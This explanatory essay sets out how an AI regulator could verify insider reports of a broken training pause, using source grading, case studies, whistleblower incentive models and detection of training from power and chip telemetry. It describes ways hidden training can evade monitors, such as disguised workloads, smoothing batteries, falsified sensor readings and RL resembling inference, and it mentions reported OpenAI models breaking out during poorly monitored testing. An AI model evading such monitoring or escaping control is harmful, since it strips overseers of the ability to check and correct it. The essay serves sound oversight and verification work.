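Anonymity also weakens a report. Justice Anthony Kennedy pointed out in *J.L.* that a truly anonymous caller can lie with impunity, while someone who risks being identified puts their credibility at stake. An insider can take that risk by giving their name to the regulator in confidence, without becoming known to the developer or the public. Reporting an event promptly can also make the account more credible. In *Prado Navarette v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a traffic stop based on an emergency call from a driver who said a particular pickup truck had run her off the road. She was describing something that had happened to her, and police found the truck about 18 minutes after the call. Similarly, an engineer's note from the night of the run is better evidence than a memory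 of it two months later.

### Grading the source and the content separately

Intelligence services give each report two grades: a letter for the source, based mainly on past record, and a number for the content. Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed this system, the Admiralty code, during the Second World War, and NATO members still use it.

| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
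| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth cannot be judged |

An officer is supposed to decide each grade independently. Otherwise a trusted source could make an unlikely story look probable, or an unknown source could make a sound one look weak.

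In one invented report, a senior researcher who has twice given the regulator accurate information says, "They never really stopped, and everyone at the top knows." The regulator rates the researcher B for that record but has nothing to check, so the report is B6. In a second invented report, an anonymous sender writes through a web form that job R7 started at 02:10 on 9 March on the 8,000 chips in the second hall and is changing the model's weights. The regulator knows nothing about the sender and has checked nothing yet, so this report is F6.

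The anonymous report is more useful than the researcher's, even though the researcher's looks more impressive. An investigator can compare the anonymous report with the developer's list of jobs. Its grade of F means only that the regulator has no history with the sender. Seniority doesn't replace that history, so the researcher would also get an F for a first report.

Suppose the job list shows that R7 did start at 02:10 on 9 March. The regulator has then confirmed the job and its start time, but it still doesn't know whether the weights changed or whether the pause covered the model. It should rate each part of the claim separately, giving the start time a 1 and the activity a 6. Upgrading the whole report to F1 would repeat the error the Court warned against in *J.L.*

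The grades are also less precise than they look. "Usually reliable" (B) has no agreed probability, so two officers can mean different things by it. Officers reportedly give most sources a B2, perhaps because it sounds favourable without committing them to much. Neither grade directly records how the source got the information, so the regulator should write that down separately.

### Curveball

The best-known recent failure of this kind of assessment involved an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories to make biological weapons and that he had worked on them. A US presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb described the case in its March 2005 report on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction.

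Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on what Curveball had told the Germans. American analysts could not question him, because the German service would not give them direct access. The one American official who met him before the war, in May 2000, came away with doubts. The official American estimate of October 2002 still stated that Iraq had mobile weapons plants, a claim based almost entirely on Curveball. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated it to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003.

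Analysts believed that three other informants corroborated Curveball's account, but military intelligence had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator. Nobody had withdrawn his original report, so analysts later used it again. A second informant took back his story in October 2003. The details that analysts confirmed in Curveball's own account showed that he had been at a particular site, but not that he knew of any weapons work there.

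After the invasion, investigators found no mobile weapons laboratories. They learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed the project began. CIA officers finally questioned him themselves in March 2004. He could not explain the contradictions, and the agency withdrew his reporting that May.

An AI regulator could end up in the analysts' position if an insider spoke only through a journalist, a lawyer or another agency. Even an honest intermediary might leave out the hesitation in an answer, or turn "I assume it was training" into "it was training". The regulator should insist on speaking to the insider directly, on a protected line if necessary, and should treat the account as unassessed until then. Further witnesses add little if they all heard the story from the same person. If the regulator later discredits a report, it should trace and correct every memo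 that relied on it.

### What documents add

Documents can establish what people wrote at the time, which an interview cannot. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models broke out in July. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Times reporters saw messages from the exchange.

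Emails like these are good evidence that the employees raised the issue before the incident, and that executives knew of it and chose to continue. They don't by themselves prove that the monitoring was poor. That was the employees' opinion, although the later breakout made it look well founded. The story also says that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards, based on what the two workers told the reporters. Asked more generally about employees' security concerns, an OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

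An email reading "Why is R7 still running?" would show that its author thought the run was continuing and had told the recipient so. But the reply might be "It's an evaluation, the weights are frozen," so an investigator should ask for the whole thread, including attachments, before drawing conclusions from one message.

The regulator also has to establish where a document came from. It should ask for the original file, because a screenshot is easy to alter and contains little of the hidden data that records an email's route and timing. Many companies' mail servers add a cryptographic signature to each message, and anyone can check that signature against a key the company publishes. A valid signature is strong evidence that the message went through the company's server and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. Internal messages often have no such signature, so a missing one is little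 evidence of forgery.

A second copy from an independent source is usually better. The regulator can order the developer to preserve its records and then request a whole category of them, such as all messages about approving large runs in the first half of March. If the insider's email is among them, it is almost certainly genuine. If it isn't, someone may have forged it, or the developer may have deleted or withheld it, and server logs or another recipient's copy may show which happened. The investigator shouldn't show the developer the insider's copy, since small differences between copies can reveal who leaked it.

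Even a genuine document doesn't prove that the sender works for the developer. Independent security researchers told the New York Times they had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications. Someone hostile to the company might have found the same flaws.

### The first interview

The investigator should start by letting the insider tell the whole story without interruption, and write down the exact words. Questions should not supply facts that the insider hasn't mentioned. If the investigator asks about "the 8,000 chips in the second hall", nobody will later be able to tell whether the insider knew that number. After the free account, the investigator can ask:

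- Which parts did you see yourself, which did you work out, and which did someone tell you? Who told you, and how did they know?
- What exactly was on the screen or in the message, and when did you see it? Did you make a note at the time?
- What makes you think the model's weights were changing? How would an evaluation or a smaller permitted run have looked different?
- Which version of the pause's terms have you read? Could someone have approved an exception or an early restart without your knowing?
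- Does your job give you access to this information? If not, how did you come across it, and who else could have?
- How many people must have known about the run, and what would each of them have seen?
- What do you expect to happen next, and on what date?
- Which records would prove you wrong?
- Where are the relevant logs, and how soon does the company normally delete them?
- Do you already have any documents, and how did you get them? (The investigator should not ask the insider to go and collect more, which could expose them or break the law.)
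- Have you told anyone else, and did anyone encourage you to come forward or help you write the report?
- Do you have a dispute with the company, or anything to gain from an investigation?
- Which of these details would identify you if we repeated them to the developer?

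## How could a competitor plant a false report, and how would it be found out?

A competitor can profit from an investigation of a paused developer even if the regulator finds nothing. Economists call the general strategy "raising rivals' costs", a phrase Steven Salop and David Scheffman introduced in 1983. A company that uses this strategy makes its competitors' business slower or more expensive instead of improving its own.

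An accused developer has to pay lawyers and take engineers off other work to find old logs. It may also extend its pause until the inquiry ends, because restarting during it would look bad. Customers and investors may hear about the allegation but not that it was found to be unsupported. The competitor might learn from the developer's confidential records if they come out in court or the regulator hires an expert who also advises the competitor.

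Suppose an inquiry delays a new model by three weeks, the model would have earned $40 million a week, and a competitor picks up a quarter of those sales (all numbers invented). The competitor gains $30 million whether or not the developer did anything wrong. If exposure would cost the competitor $300 million in damages and lost customers, planting a report pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. A regulator known for checking its informants could therefore deter some planted reports.

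Makers of brand-name drugs have used complaints in a similar way against cheaper copies. Anyone can petition the US Food and Drug Administration, and a petition questioning a generic drug's safety could delay its approval while the agency prepared an answer. In 2007, Congress told the agency not to delay approvals because of such petitions unless public health required it. The Federal Trade Commission later sued the drug company ViroPharma, alleging that it had repeatedly sent the agency baseless filings to protect its antibiotic Vancocin. The courts dismissed the case because the filings had stopped years before the lawsuit, so they never decided whether ViroPharma had abused the process.

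### Why a motive refutes nothing

A planted report is a false insider report arranged by a competitor. The sender might be an impostor, an employee paid to lie, or an employee who sincerely believes a story the competitor invented. The last would seem honest, so the investigator has to find out where the story came from. A competitor that suspects a breach can instead complain openly, so that the regulator knows who is making the claim and can ask for the evidence. It can also encourage a real insider to report something true. For example, an engineer might mention a forbidden run in a job interview at a competitor, which then finds the engineer a lawyer.

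Every leading AI developer stands to gain from trouble at another, whether or not the accused company broke its pause, so this motive can't help the regulator decide whether it did. A specific link between the insider and a competitor is slightly more informative. In the earlier example, 15 of 34 reports were true, or 44%. Suppose a competitor had encouraged three of the true reports and five of the false ones. A report known to have been encouraged would then have a three in eight chance of being true, or 38%. The regulator should examine such a report more closely but has no reason to dismiss it.

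American antitrust law takes a similar view of lawsuits that companies bring to harm competitors. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a judge must first find that a lawsuit was objectively baseless, and only then may examine why the company brought it. A well-founded lawsuit keeps its legal protection even if the company had selfish reasons for bringing it.

Proof that an insider was invented doesn't clear the developer. If the sender knew nothing about the company's training, the report isn't evidence either way, and the probability of a breach returns to what it was before the report arrived, for example 5%. But a competitor might have learned of a real breach and invented an employee to report it, to avoid revealing how it knew.

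### The Renault affair

In August 2010, the French carmaker Renault received an anonymous letter denouncing some of its executives. Its security department took over the case and obtained what looked like bank information about three of them, Michel Balthazard, Bertrand Rochette and Matthieu Tenenbaum. The information suggested that they held foreign accounts, including in Switzerland and Liechtenstein, and that someone was paying them for secrets about Renault's electric cars. In January 2011, Renault suspended and then dismissed all three, who denied everything.

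Renault's executives did not know who had supplied the information. Reuters' *Renault bosses don't know informant's name* reports that the company had paid about €250,000 for it, probably to an intermediary. According to Renault's lawyer, only two security managers knew who the informant was.

Renault's leaders nevertheless spoke as if they had proved the case. Chief executive Carlos Ghosn said on television on 23 January that the company was certain and had "multiple" proofs, according to Fox News. Chief operating officer Patrick Pélata had already blamed an organised international network, and the industry minister talked of "economic warfare". A member of parliament suggested that a Chinese intermediary was involved. China's foreign ministry called this baseless, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

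After Renault filed a criminal complaint on 13 January, French investigators could check the bank information with the authorities in the two countries. Business Report's *Renault sorry about false spy claims* (2011) reports that the replies allowed the Paris prosecutor, Jean-Claude Marin, to dismiss Renault's theory because the accounts did not exist. The Independent reported that France's domestic intelligence service also looked for the accounts and found nothing.

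On 11 March, police arrested Dominique Gevrey, one of the two security managers, at a Paris airport as he was about to fly to Guinea. He faced preliminary charges of organised fraud, which don't establish that he invented the evidence. Marin said Gevrey was the only person in contact with the alleged source, and that bank information he had supplied for the dismissal of another executive in 2009 was false too. Gevrey's lawyer said his client was innocent and had only been "a little soldier". According to The Wall Street Journal, the lawyer also said Gevrey had money in a Swiss account, but that it was meant for an informant.

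Renault apologised to the three men. WardsAuto's *Renault Board Cleans House Over Alleged Corporate-Espionage Debacle* put their compensation at €5 million to €10 million. The company also took back Philippe Clogenson, the executive it had dismissed in 2009. Pélata gave up his post, and six other employees lost theirs.

The false evidence came through the company's own security department, and investigators did not show that a competitor was involved. The accusation named a foreign company as the buyer of the secrets. A competitor could exploit the same weaknesses that let the accusation succeed.

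Renault (2011) described those weaknesses after two audits. Nobody responsible for the dismissals had critically reviewed the security department's very short notes or their source. A few people had made the decisions informally, without the internal auditors, and the accused men had no chance to answer the evidence. The company's payment controls had also failed to stop payments of more than €200,000 to little-known firms for unspecified services. Meanwhile, the board had received written assurances that the anonymous letter was going through the proper procedure.

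### The forged badge

Faking an insider takes less work than it used to. In January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claimed to be a software engineer at a food delivery company and said the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and offered worse-paid orders to those who seemed to need the money most. The post got 86,000 upvotes. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, recounts in *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* that he contacted the user and asked for proof.

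The supposed engineer sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical document marked "Confidential". It was full of formulas and diagrams, and at first it fooled Newton. But it also backed up every other accusation in the post, including ones about evading regulators, which had no place in a paper on system design. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company found further mistakes in it. He explained that companies describe their experiments in narrowly focused documents and don't write down plans to exploit people.

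Newton also noticed that the source's messages had many more spelling mistakes than the post. He asked for colleagues who could help explain the document, and the source replied, "Not really." Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect a hidden watermark in images made by Google's AI, and Gemini found one. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source said goodbye and later deleted the account.

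Nobody knows why the person did it. One specialist in digital deception thought it was probably a prank, and there is no sign that a competitor was involved. Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied the claims. The Reddit post hadn't named either company, and the forged badge pointed to Uber, but Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) reports that a DoorDash executive still felt she had to say the post wasn't about her company. A false report about one AI developer could likewise hurt the others, including the competitor that planted it.

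### How a regulator would find out

The regulator should first confirm that the person works, or worked, where they say. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking at publication records and social media and checking whether the person has the knowledge expected of their role. These checks were meant to catch impostors whom a developer or government might send to interviews in place of the relevant staff, but they also apply to a planted insider. Payslips and tax records are stronger evidence of employment than a badge. A technician employed by a cloud company won't be on the AI developer's payroll, so the investigator has to check with the cloud company, without revealing why.

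Some employees of the company would have had no way to see the run. Baker and colleagues list who would probably know about different kinds of violations. Staff who manage a computing cluster might notice undeclared work on it, and finance or procurement staff might know about a cluster the company had hidden. An accountant who reports secret payments for 8,000 chips could therefore have seen them. If the accountant also describes how the model's weights changed every night, the investigator should ask who supplied that part.

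To expose an impostor, the investigator should ask about inside details that have little to do with the run. Someone preparing a false story will concentrate on the accusation and may have nothing ready about the dull parts of the job, such as how the team reported a failed chip or who had to approve extra storage. An engineer who has worked at a similar developer can judge whether the answers make sense, as the ride-hailing engineer did for Newton. The regulator must make sure this engineer has no ties to a competitor. A real employee paid by a competitor to lie would probably still pass this test.

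Each document's origin needs to be checked separately, even if others in the same batch are genuine. Newton recalls that Russian military intelligence leaked a mixture of real and forged emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign before the 2017 French election, and that the real ones made the forgeries more convincing. A competitor that had obtained a few genuine messages from a developer could add one false message about a run. Because of AI tools, a long and detailed document is also much weaker evidence of effort or knowledge now. A detected watermark is good evidence that AI made an image, but failing to detect one is little evidence that the image is real, because many tools don't add a watermark that Google's detector can read.

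Payments and personal ties can reveal who is behind a report. The investigator can ask who is paying the insider's lawyer, whether anyone has offered the insider money or a job, and whether the insider would profit from a fall in the developer's share price. Bank or phone records could later expose a false answer. AI engineers change employers often, so a job offer from a competitor is fairly weak evidence of a plot. A payment that depends on the content of the report would be far more serious. A regulator that buys information through a middleman, as Renault did, may also create a motive to invent it.

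The strongest check is again a second copy from whoever created the record. In the Renault affair, the supposed bank details were specific enough for the Swiss and Liechtenstein authorities to disprove. If an insider hands over an invoice for a rented cluster, the regulator should ask the cloud company for its own copy. If the company has no record of that customer or invoice number, the document is probably a forgery, although the developer might have rented the chips under another name.

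Renault couldn't have ordered a Swiss bank to open its files, but it could have gone to the French authorities in August instead of January. It could also have asked why, as WardsAuto puts it, a foreign company would bribe three people for information when one would be enough.

### What rewards and penalties do

One of the main objections to paying for information is that money will attract liars. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, awards whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties their tips lead to. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) models how large a reward can be before it pays to lie.

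In the simplest version of their model, an employee knows whether the company has broken the law and decides whether to report it. A court then decides the case. If the company loses, the employee gets a reward R. If it wins, the employee pays a penalty f for a false report. Courts make two kinds of mistakes: they acquit a guilty company with probability n and convict an innocent one with probability p. An employee who cares only about money makes a true report if

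(1 − n) × R is greater than n × f

and a false one if

p × R is greater than (1 − p) × f.

A good programme makes it profitable, on average, to report a guilty company but not an innocent one. This happens if the ratio of the penalty for a failed report to the reward for a successful one, f/R, lies between p/(1 − p) and (1 − n)/n, where p is the chance that a court convicts an innocent company and n is the chance that it acquits a guilty one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that courts convict 80% of guilty companies and 10% of innocent ones. The ratio must then be between 0.11 and 4, so a reward of $1 million needs a penalty between about $111,000 and $4 million. In this version, a penalty equal to the reward always works if courts are right more than half of the time about both guilty and innocent companies.

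The model, like the Hamburg experiment, leaves out people who are honest but unsure. The table adds an engineer who thinks there is a 70% chance that the run broke the pause. It shows what each person would gain or lose on average by reporting if the reward were $1 million.

| Penalty | Insider who knows of a breach | Engineer who is 70% sure | Person who invents one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | +$790,000 | +$570,000 | +$55,000 |
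| $1 million | +$600,000 | +$180,000 | −$800,000 |
| $2 million | +$400,000 | −$230,000 | −$1.7 million |
| $5 million | −$200,000 | −$1.5 million | −$4.4 million |

A $50,000 penalty is too small to stop the liar, while a $5 million penalty deters everyone from reporting. At $2 million, the insider who is certain still reports, but the honest engineer who is unsure doesn't. Raising the penalty therefore deters unsure witnesses before certain ones.

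Less accurate courts narrow the range of penalties that work. If courts convicted 60% of guilty companies and 40% of innocent ones, the penalty for a $1 million reward would have to be between $667,000 and $1.5 million. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that rewards are unsuitable for countries with unreliable courts. Better accuracy is the only change in their model that always helps, because it encourages true reports and discourages false ones.

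If retaliation costs an insider $700,000 in lost earnings, even one who is certain of a breach loses $100,000 on average by reporting it when the reward and the penalty are both $1 million. The remedy in the model is to raise the reward until it equals the penalty plus twice the cost of retaliation, here $2.4 million. The honest insider then gains about $1 million on average, and a liar still loses money.

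Under the simple model, everyone whose case fails pays the penalty, including honest insiders who were unlucky in court. Buccirossi and colleagues also consider a fairer system, in which insiders pay only if a second trial finds that they lied. Suppose this trial convicts 70% of liars and 5% of honest people. If the penalty is $5 million and there is no retaliation, an insider who knows of a breach would now gain $750,000 on average, and the unsure engineer about $490,000. The liar would lose about $3 million. A harsh penalty therefore matters less to honest insiders if it applies only to proven lies.

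Real people may still stay silent, because few engineers would ignore even a small chance of losing $5 million or going to prison. The model leaves this out by assuming that people care only about average gains. Most engineers couldn't pay that much anyway, which is why Buccirossi and colleagues favour criminal penalties for fabrication. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

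Employees' silence also does harm. Buccirossi and colleagues cite Dyck, Morse and Zingales's finding that employees exposed 41% of known corporate frauds in industries where the False Claims Act offers rewards, such as health care, and 14% elsewhere. The industries differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Buccirossi and colleagues' model also supports not requiring employees to report inside the company first, because guilty managers could then pay them not to report elsewhere.

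Baker and colleagues propose a milder protection against lies, which is to pay only when the regulator can independently confirm the allegation. Suppose this rule reduced the chance of a reward to 1% for an invented report and 60% for a true one. A penalty of about $10,000 would then make lying for a $1 million reward unprofitable, and an honest engineer would have much less to fear from it. But the rule would pay nothing to a truthful insider whose evidence the developer had deleted. With retaliation costing $700,000, even an insider who was certain the allegation was true would need a reward of about $1.2 million to expect to come out ahead.

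Paying only for confirmed claims does little to deter a competitor, which benefits from the investigation itself and can pay the liar in advance. If the competitor paid the liar $200,000, the penalty would have to rise from about $10,000 to about $212,000 to make the lie unprofitable for the liar. No penalty can deter an impostor whom the regulator can't identify. To deter the competitor, the regulator would have to trace the payment and penalise the competitor by more than the investigation was worth to it.

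## What can power records show?

Training uses so much electricity that companies with no part in the dispute keep records of it. A run on 8,000 chips, like R7 in the earlier hypothetical example, draws about 11 megawatts (MW), as much as roughly 9,000 American homes. Neither an insider nor a competitor can easily alter the electricity company's readings, which makes the readings a good check on a fabricated claim. But they mostly show how heavily a site was used, and provide much less evidence of what it was used for.

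### Who measures the electricity

The level of detail in this table is typical, but it varies between companies.

| Record | Who holds it | Usual detail | Independent of the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | The electricity company | One average every 15 minutes to an hour | Yes |
| Site and hall meters | Whoever runs the building | Seconds to minutes | Only if a landlord runs the building |
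| Rack meters | Whoever runs the building or owns the racks | Seconds to minutes, for one cabinet of servers | Only if another company owns and runs them |
| On-site generators | The site's operator; the fuel supplier records deliveries | Minutes for output, days or months for fuel | Only the fuel records |
| Chip telemetry (readings from sensors inside the chip) | Whoever controls the servers' software | About once a second | Not if the developer controls the software |

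The utility's readings are usually the best place to start, because a regulator with the authority to demand them can get them without contacting the developer. But they leave out electricity the site generates itself. A site with its own gas turbines could draw little from the grid while its chips ran at full power, so the regulator should also ask about fuel deliveries. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors may need to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. Inspectors could also compare the readings with the site's cooling equipment and the heat the site gives off.

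Finer meters show the AI chips' power use more clearly than a whole-site reading, which also includes pumps, fans and ordinary processors, but they are harder to install. Baker and colleagues think a few standard meters might cover a whole data centre, while precise readings from individual chips could require changes to the server design.

An investigator checking a claim about the past has only the records that somebody was already keeping, because a meter that the regulator installs in May can't show what happened in March. Outside the company, those records are often just the utility's averages of power use over long intervals.

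### What a busy site proves

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts when busy, including their share of the cooling, so the whole site draws 140 MW at full load. That power per chip is realistic. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) multiplies the chips' own power by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment, then by 1.2 to include cooling and other overheads, which gives about 1.46 kilowatts for a chip rated at 700 watts.

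The meter shows 110 MW throughout the pause, or 79% of full load. That could be forbidden training, but an honest developer might have used the power for:

- inference for customers
- evaluations of models it had already trained
- smaller training runs that the terms of the pause allowed
- security testing by AI agents, of the kind OpenAI ran during its September pause

AI chips are expensive, so a developer that stops a training run will usually use them for something else. Suppose the site stays busy in 95% of cases where the developer breaks the pause and 70% of cases where it complies. The table applies these invented rates to the earlier example, in which one insider's report raised the probability of a breach to 44%.

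| Meter reading | In broken pauses | In kept pauses | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 52% |
| Quiet | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 12% |

A large training run needs a lot of electricity, but many other jobs use just as much. Low power use at a site is therefore strong evidence against the claim, but high use does little to support it.

Even 52% is too high if the insider's suspicion came from the same activity the meter recorded. An engineer who inferred a training run because the chips stayed busy has already told the regulator that the site was busy. The meter would confirm that, but it wouldn't help show that the chips were being used for training.

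A developer could make power records much more useful by promising to switch off a particular hall during the pause. If only 5% of honest developers then kept the hall busy, a busy hall would have a likelihood ratio of 19 and would raise the probability of a breach from 44% to 94%.

A small run may also be hard to spot in power records. R7's 11 MW is only 8% of this site's full load, and customers' demand could change by more than that between day and night. A low reading can still help rule out a run, because the regulator can calculate how many chips could have been busy. Suppose the site draws 40 MW when every chip is switched on but idle, and each busy chip adds 1 kilowatt. At 42 MW, at most 2,000 chips could have been busy, which is too few for R7. At 110 MW, up to 70,000 could have been. This calculation assumes that the idle machines stayed on. If most of them were off, 42 MW could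 power up to 30,000 busy chips, so the regulator also needs to know which machines were running.

A separate meter on the second hall, where the anonymous sender placed R7, would be more informative. If its reading jumped by 11 MW at 02:10 on 9 March, the start time in the report, the sender probably knew about a real job. But an evaluation would cause the same jump, so the sender could still have honestly mistaken an evaluation for training.

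### From energy to operations

Some rules, such as California's SB 53, count computing operations instead of electricity. Baker and colleagues describe how to estimate operations from power:

number of operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

Here P(t) is the power in watts at time t, and E(t) is the number of operations the chips carry out per joule at that moment. The integral adds up the results over the period.

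Two weeks at 110 MW is about 1.3 × 10^14 joules. Suppose each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts of the site's power and could in theory carry out 10^15 operations a second, or about 7 × 10^11 per joule. At a utilisation of 40% (the share of that theoretical speed a job achieves), the site would have carried out about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

E(t) is the weak point. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. If the site drew the same power at either extreme, the estimate would range from about 10^24 to 9 × 10^25 operations. Power falls when chips do less computation, but not in proportion, because chips also use energy while moving data and waiting. The regulator could narrow the range by finding out what the job was, but the nature of the job is often in dispute.

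*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, meaning how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a further factor of almost two.

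They then asked how much undeclared computing a declared job could hide even if the power meter were perfect. The amount is limited by the energy an honest run of the declared job might have used and by the time the declared job leaves free. In the worst case, the declared job takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The other 58% of the time could go to undeclared work in a simpler number format that runs twice as fast, giving 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 times the chip's normal capacity. Hidden training of a leading model would probably need the same format as the declared work, which lowers the limit to 0.66.

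These are upper limits that a real chip might not reach. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of workloads that used the same total energy, even though one did extra work equal to as much as 41% of the chip's capacity. With several further checks and assumptions, the upper limit falls to about 6%. One of those checks requires knowing the chip's clock speed, which no outside inspector can yet reliably observe. Kimpson's team tested only A100s and read the energy from the chip's own sensor, so the percentages may differ for other chips or sensors.

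In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) had been more hopeful that total energy would give a reasonable estimate of operations, though they warned that coarse readings might catch only large violations. The A100 measurements support their warning more than their optimism. An energy total can show that a site used too little energy for the alleged run, but it can't give an operation count precise enough to prove that the run took place.

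### The rhythm of pretraining

A meter that takes readings more often could record the pattern of power use as well as the total. In pretraining, thousands of chips calculate at the same time how the weights should change, each using its share of the data, and then exchange results before starting the next step. Power use is high during the calculation and drops during the exchange.

Large AI training clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper about protecting power systems from these swings. Demand from ordinary cloud computing changes over minutes or hours, because its many small jobs start and stop at different times. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives an illustrative figure of about 67 MW for the swing from 100,000 H100 chips, assuming they all move between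 idle and full power together.

Real power swings can be much shallower. In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025), power draw regularly fell back to a baseline when A100 chips trained a weather model, but not when newer H100s did. The utility's records would not show these swings in either case, because a 15-minute average covers hundreds of training steps. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) also warns that aggregate figures can hide large, rapid fluctuations.

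Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one fast meter on a whole data centre could detect the rhythm of training. Companies keep measurements at that scale private, so the researchers simulated the power. Their program follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, which happens in real runs when a chip overheats or a network link gets congested. When the operator wasn't trying to hide anything, the program recognised training in at least 96% of five-minute recordings. It gave false alarms in 1% of recordings of the same site running inference instead of the large training run.

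The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Attempts to disguise training usually failed or made it much less efficient. The most effective disguise hid 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs. In small tests, this disguise also nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard.

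These results apply best to a site that should be doing only inference, but the paused developers of 2026 had made much weaker promises. The program detects a regular cycle, which permitted training also has. Kimpson and colleagues point out that bulk evaluation may have one too.

This ambiguity can make an alarm much weaker evidence of a breach. If inference were the only innocent explanation, the likelihood ratio would be 96% ÷ 1%, or 96, and an alarm would raise the probability of a breach from 44% to 99%. But if half of honest developers run permitted jobs that set off the same alarm, the ratio is about 1.9, and the probability rises only to 60%.

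Power records would also miss some training. The smallest run in the simulations used 20% of the computing equipment's power, and R7 would use about 8%. Batteries that smooth a site's demand to protect the grid can also erase the rhythm, even if nobody installed them for that purpose. The regulator would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

### Recognising training on a single chip

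Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured power close to the chip rather than simulating it. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models in training and inference and of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. A program told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training was most recognisable when the chip updated the weights, which caused a short, deep dip in power.

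They also recorded training disguised in four ways, and tested a program on each disguise after it had been given examples of only the other three. The program caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% after they added a rule that looks for the dip. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

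In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors built into chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and other readings once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their program distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. A developer that controls the server software could also falsify the readings, so the method needs hardware that prevents tampering. It would suit a cloud company checking its customers better than a regulator checking a developer that owns its chips.

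Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly flagged 3.06% of the runs that weren't training. At that rate, it would flag about 3,000 chips on a site with 100,000 chips and no training at all. Random errors would be scattered and brief, so a run like R7 should stand out if the program flags 8,000 neighbouring chips at once for two weeks. However, if a large evaluation resembled training, the errors would not be random, and the program could flag every chip the evaluation used.

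A different approach is to record the permitted work and flag anything that doesn't match. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

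This would fit a narrow pause better than a general search for training, because the developer could declare its permitted jobs at the start. The monitor's reliability would then depend on the first recordings. When Kimpson left a permitted job out of them completely, the monitor raised constant alarms, which made the mistake obvious. When the recordings included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign that it had failed. Inspectors would therefore have to be sure what the chips were doing during those recordings.

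Neither probe study shows how well its method works across a cluster of thousands of chips. Researchers are still collecting basic data. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), for example, is a set of power recordings of inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Each recording has a score for how much of its variation is concentrated in a few frequencies. The variation is more concentrated when the rhythm is regular.

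### Why reinforcement learning is harder to see

None of these detection studies tested RL, in which the model uses inference to generate attempts at tasks. Morrison and colleagues measured the energy this took for Olmo 3, a family of openly published models. For the largest reasoning model, generating attempts took 87% of the energy used in the final stages of training, which were mostly RL. They call this generation "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment".

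The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and generating them took about eight times as long as the training step that followed. The chips that generated them drew about 600 watts each. A separate group of chips updated the weights and drew only 130–220 watts each, because they spent about three-quarters of their time waiting. An idle H100 draws roughly 100 watts.

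A regulator reading power meters could therefore misjudge both groups of chips. The generating chips would look like chips serving customers, and the updating chips might look almost idle. Low power draw in a hall is strong evidence against pretraining there, but weaker evidence against RL, since the hall could contain the chips that are updating the weights.

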